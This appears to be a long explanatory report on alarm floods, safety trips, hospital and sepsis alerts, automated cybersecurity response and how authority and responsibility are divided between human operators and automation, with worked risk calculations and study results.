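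A plant with 144 alarms a day meets the average target of one every ten minutes, even if 100 of them arrive in the same quarter of an hour. Plants therefore also count alarm floods. Drawing on ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines a flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

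These figures don't measure how much work each alarm causes. One alarm that takes 20 minutes to diagnose can occupy an operator for longer than five simple ones. A manager could also meet a target by switching off useful alarms, so reviewing individual alarms should come before trying to meet a target.

Most alarm floods contain a lot of repetition. When a plant shuts down, pumps stop and pressures fall as they should, and each change can trigger its own alarm. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends showing the alarm that triggered the shutdown, hiding the ones that follow from it, and alerting the operator if an expected change does not happen, for example if a valve fails to close. The hidden alarms should remain available on detailed screens. If the signal used to decide whether to hide an alarm is unreliable, the alarm should stay visible.

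Alarms also repeat when a measurement hovers around a limit. If the tank alarm sounds at 75% and resets at 74.9%, small waves on the surface can set it off repeatedly. Resetting it only at 72% would stop most of this without delaying the first alarm. Operators can also set a nuisance alarm aside temporarily, known as shelving. The Directorate treats this as a last resort and wants a record of who changed the alarm, why, and for how long.

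### Alarms and safety trips

A safety trip is an automatic action that brings equipment to a safe state, usually by shutting it down. Plants often use an alarm and a trip for the same hazard, with the alarm set at a lower limit. In an example from the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, a separator vessel on an oil platform has an alarm for a high level and a trip for a very high one. An operator who responds to the alarm can avoid a total production shutdown. If the operator misses it, the trip stops production to protect the platform.

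A trip is needed because people miss alarms or respond wrongly. HSE's *Control systems* assumes that even in a well-designed system, an operator will typically fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a company may be able to claim a failure rate of one in 100, but no better. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* accordingly describes a low-integrity alarm function, including the operator's response, as reducing risk by a factor of up to ten.

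If a fault threatens to overfill a tank once every two years, an alarm that fails one time in ten would allow an overflow about once every 20 years. Adding a trip that fails one time in 100 reduces this to once every 2,000 years, if the alarm and the trip fail independently. If they share a level sensor, and that sensor causes all of the trip's failures, the alarm will be silent every time the trip fails. The tank would then overflow about once every 200 years, as often as it would with the trip alone.

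The two also need different treatment after they activate. An alarm that reports a completed trip shouldn't have high priority, because the operator can no longer prevent the shutdown. She now needs to check that the valves have closed and the pumps have stopped.

Staff sometimes have to disable a trip, for example to test a sensor. They can block the sensor's signal to the shutdown logic, or the logic's signal to a particular valve or pump. Either block leaves the plant with less protection than its design assumes, so the Directorate wants operators to have a permanent list of disabled functions that records the time, purpose, expected duration and person responsible.

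### Shutting down a nuclear reactor

A reactor protection system continuously compares measurements such as neutron level, coolant pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If a measurement passes its limit, the system cuts the current and the rods fall into the core, which stops the chain reaction within a few seconds. A power failure also cuts the current, so the rods fall then too.

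Operators can also shut down the reactor with a button. Neither they nor the system can block a shutdown the other starts, which makes sense because a stopped reactor is nearly always safer than a running one.

After the chain reaction stops, radioactive decay in the fuel initially produces about 6% of the reactor's full power, and the core needs cooling for days. Operators have time to help with this, but designers commonly assume they will take no action in the first 30 minutes after an accident begins. Practice varies between countries. Until then, automatic or passive systems have to keep the core safe while operators read the instruments and work out what has happened.

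The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows what can go wrong when operators can override an automatic response before they understand the problem. The reactor shut down automatically, and emergency pumps automatically started to inject water. Operators wrongly thought there was too much water in the system and cut the flow within minutes. Coolant was escaping through a stuck valve, and part of the core melted.

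A needless trip that stops a 1,000-megawatt reactor for a day costs about £1.4 million in lost sales if electricity sells for £60 a megawatt-hour. The trip also changes temperature and pressure suddenly, which strains equipment and puts demands on backup systems that can fail.

Designers reduce these trips by having several measuring channels vote. The table assumes that in a given period each channel has a 1% chance of triggering falsely and a 1% chance of missing a real fault, and that the channels fail independently.

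| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of a needless trip | Chance of missing a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any two of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

With two channels, reducing one kind of error roughly doubles the other, but three or more channels reduce both. The Boeing 737 MAX software fits the table's top row, since one faulty sensor was enough to move the stabiliser. Voting doesn't help if a technician has miscalibrated every channel in the same way, so reactors often measure different quantities to detect the same fault.

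### Warnings and blocked orders in hospitals

A hospital computer that blocks a dangerous prescription resembles a safety trip that shuts down a reactor, but blocking a prescription is not a comparably safe default, because withholding a drug can also harm the patient. Designers can choose a passive alert that only displays information, an alert that the doctor has to answer, usually by giving a reason for going ahead, or a hard stop that blocks the order.

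Two randomised trials in 2010 tested these options on drugs that can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin, which prevents blood clots. In one trial, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a passive alert or a customised one that required a response. Clinicians gave up the order after 28% of the passive alerts (154 of 560) and 25% of the customised ones (114 of 464), so requiring a response had no apparent benefit.

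The other trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, involved 1,981 clinicians and tested an alert that blocked orders for warfarin together with an antibiotic. Clinicians gave up the order in 57% of cases when the computer blocked it (111 of 194), compared with 14% under the hospitals' standard practice (20 of 148). But the block also delayed the antibiotic for two patients who needed it and warfarin for two others. The researchers stopped the trial early.

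The block prevented about 85 more of these orders than standard practice would have, or about 21 for each known delay. The trial was too small to show how many bleeds this avoided. If one in 50 of the combined prescriptions had led to a serious bleed, the block would have prevented one or two. Because a missed antibiotic can be fatal, preventing those bleeds could outweigh the four delays only if the delays did little harm.

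A hospital that uses hard stops therefore needs a quick way to override them. It could have a pharmacist on call at all hours who can release an order within ten minutes, and measure how long releases take. It could also reserve hard stops for orders that are almost never right, such as a daily dose of a drug that patients should take weekly.

Even an alert that blocks nothing may do harm. F. Perry Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients in six American hospitals to care with or without pop-up alerts about failing kidneys. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the others. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died with alerts and 8.6% without. Those hospitals had only 765 of the patients, so chance may explain part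 of the difference. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no single treatment, so no one response to the alert would have suited every patient.

### AI alerts for sepsis

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has a clearer response. Staff examine the patient, take blood tests and quickly give antibiotics if the results and symptoms support it. Many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis using their records and alerts staff when the risk is high.

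The accuracy of these systems varies widely. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested an early version of a model by Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. In 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, the model flagged 6,971 patients. It detected only a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had not promptly treated the sepsis in 183 of the flagged patients, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of these.

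A system called TREWS, which asks a doctor or nurse to assess the patient and confirm or dismiss the alert, had better results. In a 2022 study of five hospitals, Adams, Henry and colleagues followed 6,877 sepsis patients whom the software had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. But response times were not randomised, so staff may have been quicker to confirm cases that were easier to recognise and treat.

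Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 6,217 sepsis patients treated before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced another AI alert, which went to nurses. The death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, though other changes in care over the same period could have contributed.

A large randomised trial of a simpler alert provides stronger evidence. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced electronic sepsis screening at randomly assigned times on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. The screening used a short rule based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alert. This supports giving nurses and doctors a prompt with a known response, but does not show that an AI model would do better than the rule.

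### Tiered responses in computer security

Security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's computers and networks, receive far more alerts than their staff can check. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) puts the typical load at 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day, most of them false. At five minutes each, checking even 10,000 alerts would take 833 hours.

Attackers can also move faster than analysts can respond. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 29 minutes between an attacker's first access and the move to a second machine, with a fastest recorded time of 27 seconds. An analyst may be able to respond within 29 minutes but not within 27 seconds, which is the main argument for containing attacks automatically, for example by isolating a machine or blocking an account.

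Automatic containment can nevertheless stop fewer attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulation with 73 attack cases over two days. In one version, a person reviewed every alert. In another, a language model isolated a machine or user when it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts it judged harmless, and left the rest to a person.

| | Person reviews every alert | Software acts on most alerts |
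|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 of 73 | 17 of 73 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The software was faster but contained 15 fewer attacks, partly because it closed alerts about real attacks. It saved about 140 reviews over the two days, or nine reviews for each additional attack that got through. It also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced these mistaken actions only to 1.3 a day.

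Closing an alert is a form of authority that is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. In this simulation, closing alerts automatically let attacks continue that a person might have caught. A designer could let the software isolate machines when its confidence is high but require a human check before it closes an alert, though this would mean more reviews.

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for schools and universities that matches its response to each alert's risk. Fixed rules classify alerts as high, medium or low risk. For a high-risk alert, the system may block the source immediately if the organisation's policy allows it. For a medium-risk alert, it waits for an administrator's approval before acting. For a low-risk alert, it only monitors the source, but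 repeated activity can raise the risk category.

A wrong block could cut off many people at once because students often share a network address. The prototype therefore checks a list of protected addresses when an alert arrives and again just before acting. Its blocks can expire, and administrators can reverse them. If a crash interrupts an action, the system checks whether the block is in place rather than simply repeating the action. If that check is inconclusive, it leaves the case to a person. A small language model explains alerts to administrators but cannot change the risk level or the response.

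All 96 functional tests gave the expected results, including 30 that checked whether alerts close to a boundary went into the right category. Processing took 33 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. When eight medium-risk alerts arrived together, one waited almost two minutes for the model. Huynh and colleagues also compared the model's explanations with prewritten ones. The prewritten ones met all the automatic quality criteria in all 30 cases, while the model's met them in 18 of 30, even after correction by other software. The test favoured prewritten text because it used only familiar kinds of alert.

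These results show that the prototype follows its rules, but not whether the rules are good. If a threshold classified a busy computer room as a high-risk attack, the system would block the room as specified. Huynh and colleagues used simulated alerts on a single computer and did not measure false responses, interruptions to services or administrators' workload. They also did not run a long-term trial with administrators, so the tests can't show how long medium-risk alerts would wait for approval at night.

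SENTINEL-RL sorts actions instead of alerts. It collects information automatically. It takes reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second program has checked the evidence, and it needs a person's approval for drastic steps such as disconnecting a machine. But other parts of the paper state that every change needs human approval, so it isn't clear how much authority the software has. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report that a complete cycle, including human approval, takes a median of 6.3 seconds, but their breakdown of that time ends when the software has written its recommendation and includes no time for a person to read or approve it.

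The expected-value test requires sorting by alert to capture the harm from waiting, and by action to capture the harm from a mistake. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose allowing automatic defence only when its actions are limited in scope and people can interrupt them, recover from them and reconstruct what happened.

Some steps fail that standard, however urgent they are. Boboila and colleagues give the example of resetting the password of a network's main administrator account. Services and scheduled tasks may have stored the old password, nobody has a reliable list of them, and the organisation may need the same account to recover. They conclude that no automated system can safely trigger the reset. An automated system can restrict the account and alert an operator, but lifting the restriction too early lets the attacker back in. Blocks that expire automatically carry the same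 risk.

Reversing an action does not always undo its consequences. Staff can reconnect the hospital's prescriptions server in a minute, but a patient may already have missed a dose. Similarly, pausing an AI agent is harmless only if its unfinished task can wait. If the hospital's software holds a large outgoing transfer for ten minutes instead of disconnecting the server, the wards keep their access to prescriptions. The software can alert a named engineer, who uses that time to decide whether to disconnect the server. If the engineer does not answer, the alert can go to a deputy.

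## Changing an alert's authority as the situation changes

The hospital's security software could have different authority at different hours, even with the same detector, because people can respond faster at some times than at others. During the day, when an engineer can look at an alert within a minute, the software might only send a message. At night, when the engineer on call may be asleep, the software might hold a suspicious transfer by itself.

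Automation is adaptable when a person changes the allocation of work, as when the engineer switches the software to automatic holds before going home. It is adaptive when the software makes the switch itself, for example because nobody has answered an alert for five minutes. Some researchers use "adaptive" for both. In either case, control of a task passes between person and machine while the system is running, which engineers call trading of authority.

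Airline crews shift control between themselves and the automation on every flight. Pilots usually control both course and height during take-off, hand over one or both to the automation in the climb and cruise, and may take one back to land. An adaptive system is supposed to switch control according to a criterion that improves safety, performance or workload, and Inagaki points out that not every switch meets this standard. In his example, strong winds force a crew to use a runway without equipment for automatic landing, so the pilots have to fly a stressful approach over mountains by hand, taking over control just as their workload peaks.

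### What can trigger a change

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person's command | A pilot engages the autopilot | It adds work when the person is busiest |
| An event | A driver doesn't respond to an obstacle alert | The same event burdens some people more than others |
| Workload | An operator has too many tasks at once | A limit set for the average operator may suit few real ones |
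| Performance | An operator misses several signals in a row | Performance has already fallen |
| Physiological signs | Heart rate or pupil size changes | The signs fluctuate quickly, and some people object to the monitoring |
| Time remaining | An aircraft is seconds from the ground | The machine has to estimate the deadline correctly |

Designers can combine triggers to make up for the weaknesses of each. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, for instance, Rauffet (2021) classifies an operator's workload from both physiological and behavioural data.

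Even a reliable measurement can be hard to interpret. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a car whose lane-keeping system detects from the forces on the steering wheel that the driver has hardly steered for a while. The system could return the steering to her to make her pay attention. But she may be inactive because she relies on the system too much or because she is drowsy, and returning the steering to a drowsy driver could be dangerous.

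Experiments have produced mixed results on whether the person or the machine should start the change. In one that Inagaki reviews, people managed a set of tasks more efficiently if they chose when to automate one of them. In others, leaving the choice to people worked less well when workload rose suddenly, and tired participants were less likely to switch on the automation when they needed it. Rouse, who helped develop adaptive automation in the 1970s, argued that a person with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little help.

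The best level of authority can also depend on whether operators are short of time or overloaded. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the response to a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant. The crew and automation finished fastest when the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it. The operator's workload was lowest when the automation acted first and then informed the operator. The simulation involved no real operators, but it suggests that a plant might want different settings for a rushed crew and an overloaded one.

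### An engine-failure alert during take-off

When pilots get an alert during the take-off run, their deadline for stopping is the decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. At V1 or above, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing, because there may not be enough runway left to stop.

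The rule is simple, but pilots may have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki notes that aircraft run off the runway every year after pilots wrongly reject a take-off.

His probability model assumes that the sensor sometimes gives a false alert, and that the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate over whether the alert is right. Wrong and late decisions have costs that vary with the situation. The model compares the expected loss after an alert if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer decides. It gives three results:

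- When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- When it is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate, the computer should have authority.
- Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots a second. A pilot who takes three seconds to check an alert that comes at 80 knots can still stop easily. If the alert comes at 136 knots, the same pilot starts to brake at 148 knots. If braking slows the aircraft by 3 metres per second every second, it needs about 250 metres more runway than if braking had begun at V1.

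Suppose also that a late stop does 100 units of harm, and that the computer stops the aircraft after every alert below V1. The pilot recognises false alerts, and the pilot's only error is sometimes stopping too late. A needless stop does more harm at higher speeds.

| Speed at the alert | Harm from a needless stop | Chance that the pilot stops too late | Expected harm, pilot decides | Expected harm, computer decides, 80% of alerts right | Expected harm, computer decides, 50% of alerts right |
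|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 knots | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 120 knots | 5 | 2% | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 136 knots | 20 | 30% | 30 | 4 | 10 |

At 80 knots the pilot is the better choice because there is time to catch false alerts. At 136 knots the computer is better even if half the alerts are false, because checking an alert takes longer than the one second left. At 120 knots the choice depends on how reliable the alert is. A pilot who never hesitated would be better than the computer at every speed, so Inagaki's second result applies only if the pilot might hesitate.

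Inagaki proved his results mathematically, so they are only as reliable as the model's assumptions. The proof can't show how often real pilots hesitate, which an airline would need to know to choose the speed at which authority should pass to the computer. *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995) had already applied a similar approach to large, complex systems and accounted for operators who distrust a computerised warning. It also found that insisting on human control in every situation was unwise.

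Better displays could help a pilot who keeps authority throughout. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in an experiment that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" was more effective. According to Inagaki, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with trading of authority. Another approach is to help pilots judge how well the aircraft is accelerating and slowing. *The effect of an advisory system on pilots' go/no-go decision during take-off* reports promising results for a prototype of this kind in a full-flight simulator.

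### Evidence gathered for the nuclear regulator

Nuclear operators rarely face a deadline as sharp as V1, and the evidence on adaptive automation in their work is less definite. O'Hara and Higgins's (2020) review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, found that adaptive automation generally improved performance, perhaps partly because people who experience several degrees of automation understand it better.

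Adaptive automation had mixed effects on workload and situation awareness. Workload tended to be lower than with manual work but higher than with fixed automation. Some experiments compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so they can't separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of having any automation.

Adaptive automation might also help people notice failures, which they do less often when automation does more of the work. O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment that tested this directly. Participants in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. Some periodically had to monitor the engines themselves, and afterwards they were about 66% better at detecting an automation failure. One version of the experiment returned the task to people on a fixed schedule, so the gain may have come from occasional practice rather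 than from adapting to their needs.

Switching causes problems of its own. In an experiment with the video game Tetris, switching in either direction between manual and automatic help disrupted players' concentration, although the switches followed a schedule and may have come at bad moments. Inagaki describes another experiment, in which a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles made performance worse.

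A badly chosen trigger can cause such cycles by accident. If automation takes over whenever a workload score rises above 80 and withdraws whenever it falls below 80, the task will keep moving between automation and operator while the score wavers around 80. The tank alarm that sounded at 75% and reset at 72% avoided a similar problem. The automation could likewise take over at 80 and withdraw at 60, or switch only after a change in the score has lasted for some time. O'Hara and Higgins suggest that methods for dealing with repeating alarms might help, but they found no research showing how long each arrangement should last.

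People can also lose track of who is doing what. Studies of cockpit automation show that pilots often don't notice when its mode changes. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they had set the automation to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. They didn't notice the clues on their displays that the descent was wrong, and the aircraft crashed.

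Drivers can come to depend on alerts that prompt them to take over control, as they can on collision warnings. Inagaki tested this with 20 students using adaptive cruise control that could brake only gently. When the car ahead braked hard, the system alerted the driver to take over. After seven trials with correct alerts, the system gave none in the next trial, and drivers responded significantly later than they had before.

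The display therefore has to show who is in control and what the machine is about to do. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, concludes from a review of adaptive automation in military aircraft that pilots need to know what the automation is doing and what it will do soon, particularly during handovers.

O'Hara and Higgins found no guidance for designers on how many arrangements operators can keep track of, where to set the triggers, or how long to wait before switching again. Most of the experiments used simplified tasks, and many of the participants were students. Few adaptive systems were in real use. The two nuclear examples that O'Hara and Higgins name, from General Electric and Électricité de France, change only when an operator tells them to, so they are adaptable in the stricter sense.

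### When taking over is worth the cost

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) gives a method for calculating when authority should switch between a human and a machine. In its model, one of them controls a robot at any moment, and both aim to minimise the same total penalty. This includes penalties for poor control and for switching, such as the effort a person needs to turn her attention to the robot.

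Suppose the machine is in control, and let D be the future cost that the team would save if the human had control instead. The human can try to override the machine, which costs h and succeeds with probability p. Alternatively, the machine can ask her to take over and she can agree. That always succeeds, but it also costs the machine a. The expected net savings are

override: pD − h

agreed handover: D − h − a

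An override is better than leaving the machine in control if D is greater than h/p. It is better than an agreed handover if D is less than a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

p > h / (h + a)

In their example, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. If p is 0.7, an override is best when D is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handover is better when D is larger. If p is 0.3, an override is never best, and the team should rely on agreed handovers.

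The threshold shows only whether an override can be the best way to give the human control. Whether she would do the job better depends on D. It is also unclear what p measures. Banik and Hovakimyan describe it as how likely the human is to intervene, but in the equations it is the chance of success once she has decided to intervene. An inattentive operator and one with a faulty switch would both have a low p, although they need different remedies.

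Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone descending to a set height, with 1,000 random starting positions and speeds.

| Strategy | Average total cost | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Switch according to the model | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 |
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 |

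The model's costs were 6% lower than with the human always in control and 11% lower than with the machine always in control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which contradict its results. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switching for the error-based strategy's poor result. But that strategy switched about half as often as the model, so bad timing is a more likely explanation than the number of switches.

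The "human" in the study was a second control program that corrected errors faster but at a higher cost, and the researchers chose the values of p in advance. The model assumes that the costs are known and that the robot responds in a simple, linear way. The descent lasted three seconds, which would leave a real person little time to notice a problem and take over. The paper supports considering the cost of a switch before making it, but its numbers can't be used to decide when a real operator should intervene.

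### Revising authority from operating records

An organisation can also change an alert's authority between periods of use, when staff have time to examine what happened. The procedure below is an untested proposal, though some research is relevant to parts of it.

1. **Log alerts and outcomes.** Record whether each alert was right, who responded, how long they took, and whether any override was correct. Include a sample of periods without alerts to look for misses.
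2. **Compare the results with limits set in advance.** Otherwise a manager who likes the system can always find a reason to give it more authority.
3. **Change one step.** Move from a message to a temporary hold, for example, and not straight to disconnecting a server.
4. **Recheck.** Collect new records under the new arrangement before changing anything else.

The hospital could apply this to its data-theft alert, which now only sends a message. It might allow automatic ten-minute holds if at least 30% of alerts are right, and withdraw that permission if the share falls below 20%. The gap between the two thresholds keeps small changes in accuracy from repeatedly switching the permission on and off. The hospital can use the expected-value test to set the 30% threshold. If staff respond too late to half of the real thefts, automatic holds are worthwhile at that accuracy as long as a needless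 hold does less than about a fifth of the harm of a theft.

If four of the first ten alerts are right, the true share of correct alerts could plausibly be from 12% to 74%, so the hospital should wait before introducing the hold. Once 40 of the first 100 are right, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%, and the hospital can introduce it. A serious mistake is a reason to reduce the alerts' authority immediately.

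Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p from such records by dividing the number of times a person overrode the machine by the number of times she could have. For example, 12 overrides in 40 opportunities gives 0.3. They give recent decisions more weight to track changes over time. They leave experiments with people to future work.

They suggest alerting the operator if the estimate is too low, and building her trust in the machine if the estimate stays high. Building her trust could be harmful if the detector has got worse, because she would then be right to override it often. Recording whether each override was correct helps the organisation tell whether the operator intervenes too much or the machine needs less authority.

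The recheck gets harder as the software gains authority, because once it holds transfers by itself, the log no longer shows whether staff would have stopped them in time. To find out, the hospital could occasionally go back to messages for a week, or stage a harmless transfer with the automatic hold switched off. The engine-monitoring experiment suggests that this practice might also help staff notice when the software fails.

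## Checking that authority, ability and responsibility match

When a hospital lets its security software hold suspicious transfers automatically, the engineer on call no longer decides about each transfer. She may still have to answer for a hold that keeps test results from reaching a ward, so she has to keep checking what the software is holding. The hospital created this work by giving the software authority while leaving her responsible, but nobody planned it or gave her time for it. A review of an alert has to look for people who are responsible for decisions they don't control, and for people who have more authority than they are able to use.

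### Requirements for a division of work

Most methods of function allocation ask who is better at each task. A division of work can pass that test and still fail in use, so it has to meet several requirements:

1. Each person or machine is capable of every function it has, taken one at a time.
2. Each can handle all of its functions together, even at the busiest moments.
3. The division doesn't create more coordination than people and machines can manage.
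4. It suits the way the work unfolds, and leaves people room to change their approach when something unexpected happens.
5. It results from a deliberate decision, early enough in the design to change it.

The driver on the motorway meets the first requirement because she can brake, check her mirrors and look after a child, but she fails the second because she can't do all three at once. Coordination can be a problem even when nobody is overloaded. If a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch while automation controls the engines, every automatic change of speed can force the pilot to correct the pitch. Such effects may show up only in a simulator or in service. By then a redesign may cost so much that the company works around the problem with procedures and training.

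A manager who gives a task to a colleague considers whether he can do it and whether he can answer for the result. Designers who give a task to a machine tend to consider only whether it can do the task in the conditions they expect. Someone else then has to answer for the result, so she has to monitor the machine. If she can't tell whether the machine is right, she has no sound basis for deciding how far to trust it. After an accident, investigators may still call her trust, or her lack of it, a human error.

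Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State University, made a similar argument at a conference in 2026. She said a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility for a safe flight (Aerospace America, 2026). She also said most automation can't recognise its own limits and ask for help. The person supervising it therefore has to wait for something to go wrong and then step in fast enough, often in a situation they have rarely practised.

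### Four ways to divide a descent

*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's report to NASA, describes a simulation that counted this extra monitoring. The team at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which included Pritchett and Karen Feigh, modelled a Boeing 747 descending towards Los Angeles, with a computer model in place of the pilot. They compared four divisions of work. In one highly automated version, which no airline had yet introduced, air traffic control sends instructions straight to the aircraft's computer.

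| Division | What the pilot does | Mismatched functions | Pilot actions per flight | Interruptions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Confirms the instructions that the computer receives | 3 | 543 | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | Receives the instructions and programs the computer | 2 | 544 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | Sets height and speed, while the computer follows the route | 1 | 902 | 0.99 |
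| Mostly manual | Sets heading, height and speed | 0 | 773 | 1.03 |

The team counted a function as mismatched if the automation carried it out while the pilot remained responsible for it. In the highly automated version, the mismatched functions were managing the vertical path, following the route and communicating with controllers.

The last row shows zero mismatches only because the team considered the automation responsible for basic tasks, on the assumption that it was certified for them. Even in the mostly manual version, the autopilot moves the controls to hold the heading, airspeed and rate of descent. If only people can be responsible for these tasks, each of the four versions has three more mismatches, but their order stays the same.

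The team ran 360 simulated flights. Some were normal descents, and in others the controller was too late in giving permission to descend, the route changed unexpectedly or there was an unexpected tailwind. The modelled pilot either responded only to immediate needs, made regular checks, or looked ahead. It could handle up to three, seven or 50 tasks at once, where 50 represented no limit. The table counts pilot actions in the flights with no limit.

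The measures covered workload, how well each party's tasks fitted together, mismatches, interruptions, conditions the automation couldn't handle, the pilot's freedom to adapt, the predictability of the pilot's work, and flight performance.

Monitoring made up most of the pilot's work in the two more automated versions. Johnson concludes that automation changed the work without reducing the total. The change is clear, but the claim about the total is too strong, because the pilot performed 30% fewer actions in the highly automated version than in the mostly manual one. That difference was not statistically significant, but the team chose the flight conditions instead of sampling real flights, so we can learn little from a significance test.

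When the simulated pilot could handle only three tasks at once, monitoring was affected most. The simulated pilot who responded only to immediate needs did none of the monitoring that the mismatches required. Both results follow largely from how the team built the model, which usually gave monitoring a low priority and left most checks out of that pilot's routine. They are predictions, not observations of real pilots. If they are right, when pilots are busiest they stop doing the work that is supposed to make up for a mismatch.

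No version performed best in all conditions. When permission to descend came late, the two more manual versions broke fewer of the route's height and speed restrictions. The computer kept to a preset rate of descent, and the modelled pilot didn't notice that limit. In a tailwind, the two more automated versions did better because the computer adjusted the path constantly. The mostly manual version had no mismatches, but its pilot had about five times as many interruptions during checklists and briefings as the pilot in the more automated versions. Counting mismatches shows where someone will need time and information for monitoring, but it doesn't show which design is best.

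### Measuring a person's influence

A count of mismatches gives every function the same weight, whether the person affects the outcome a great deal or hardly at all. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, offers a measure of that influence. It is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the automation did:

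responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the person and machine together end up taking. Y stands for what the automation measured, concluded and recommended. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in units called bits. For an outcome that happens with probability p and otherwise doesn't,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about the action once Y is known. A score of 0 means the automation's output fully determines the action, and a score of 1 means the action doesn't depend on the automation.

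Suppose security software examines 100 servers and recommends disconnecting 50. An analyst can accept or reverse each recommendation. She accepts 49 of the 50 recommendations to disconnect a server and 49 of the 50 to leave one running. Half of the servers end up disconnected, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, there is only a 2% chance that she did something else, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.14 bits. Her score is 14%, although she has the final say about every server.

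| Recommendations the analyst accepts | Uncertainty remaining | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 0% |
| 98% | 0.14 bits | 14% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 81% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 100% |

The score depends on how hard it is to predict her decisions from the recommendations. Reversing one recommendation in ten gives her 47%, not 10%, and an analyst who reverses every recommendation scores 0% because her decisions are completely predictable. The score does not show whether her changes are improvements, since an analyst who decides by tossing a coin scores 100%. A reviewer should therefore also check how many of her reversals were correct.

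The calculation also needs to include cases in which the software recommended no action, because a log of alerts alone can make an operator look fully in charge. If the organisation looks only at the 50 servers that the software recommended disconnecting, the recommendation never varies, so it explains none of the variation in what happens. The analyst's score then rises from 14% to 100%, although her behaviour is the same.

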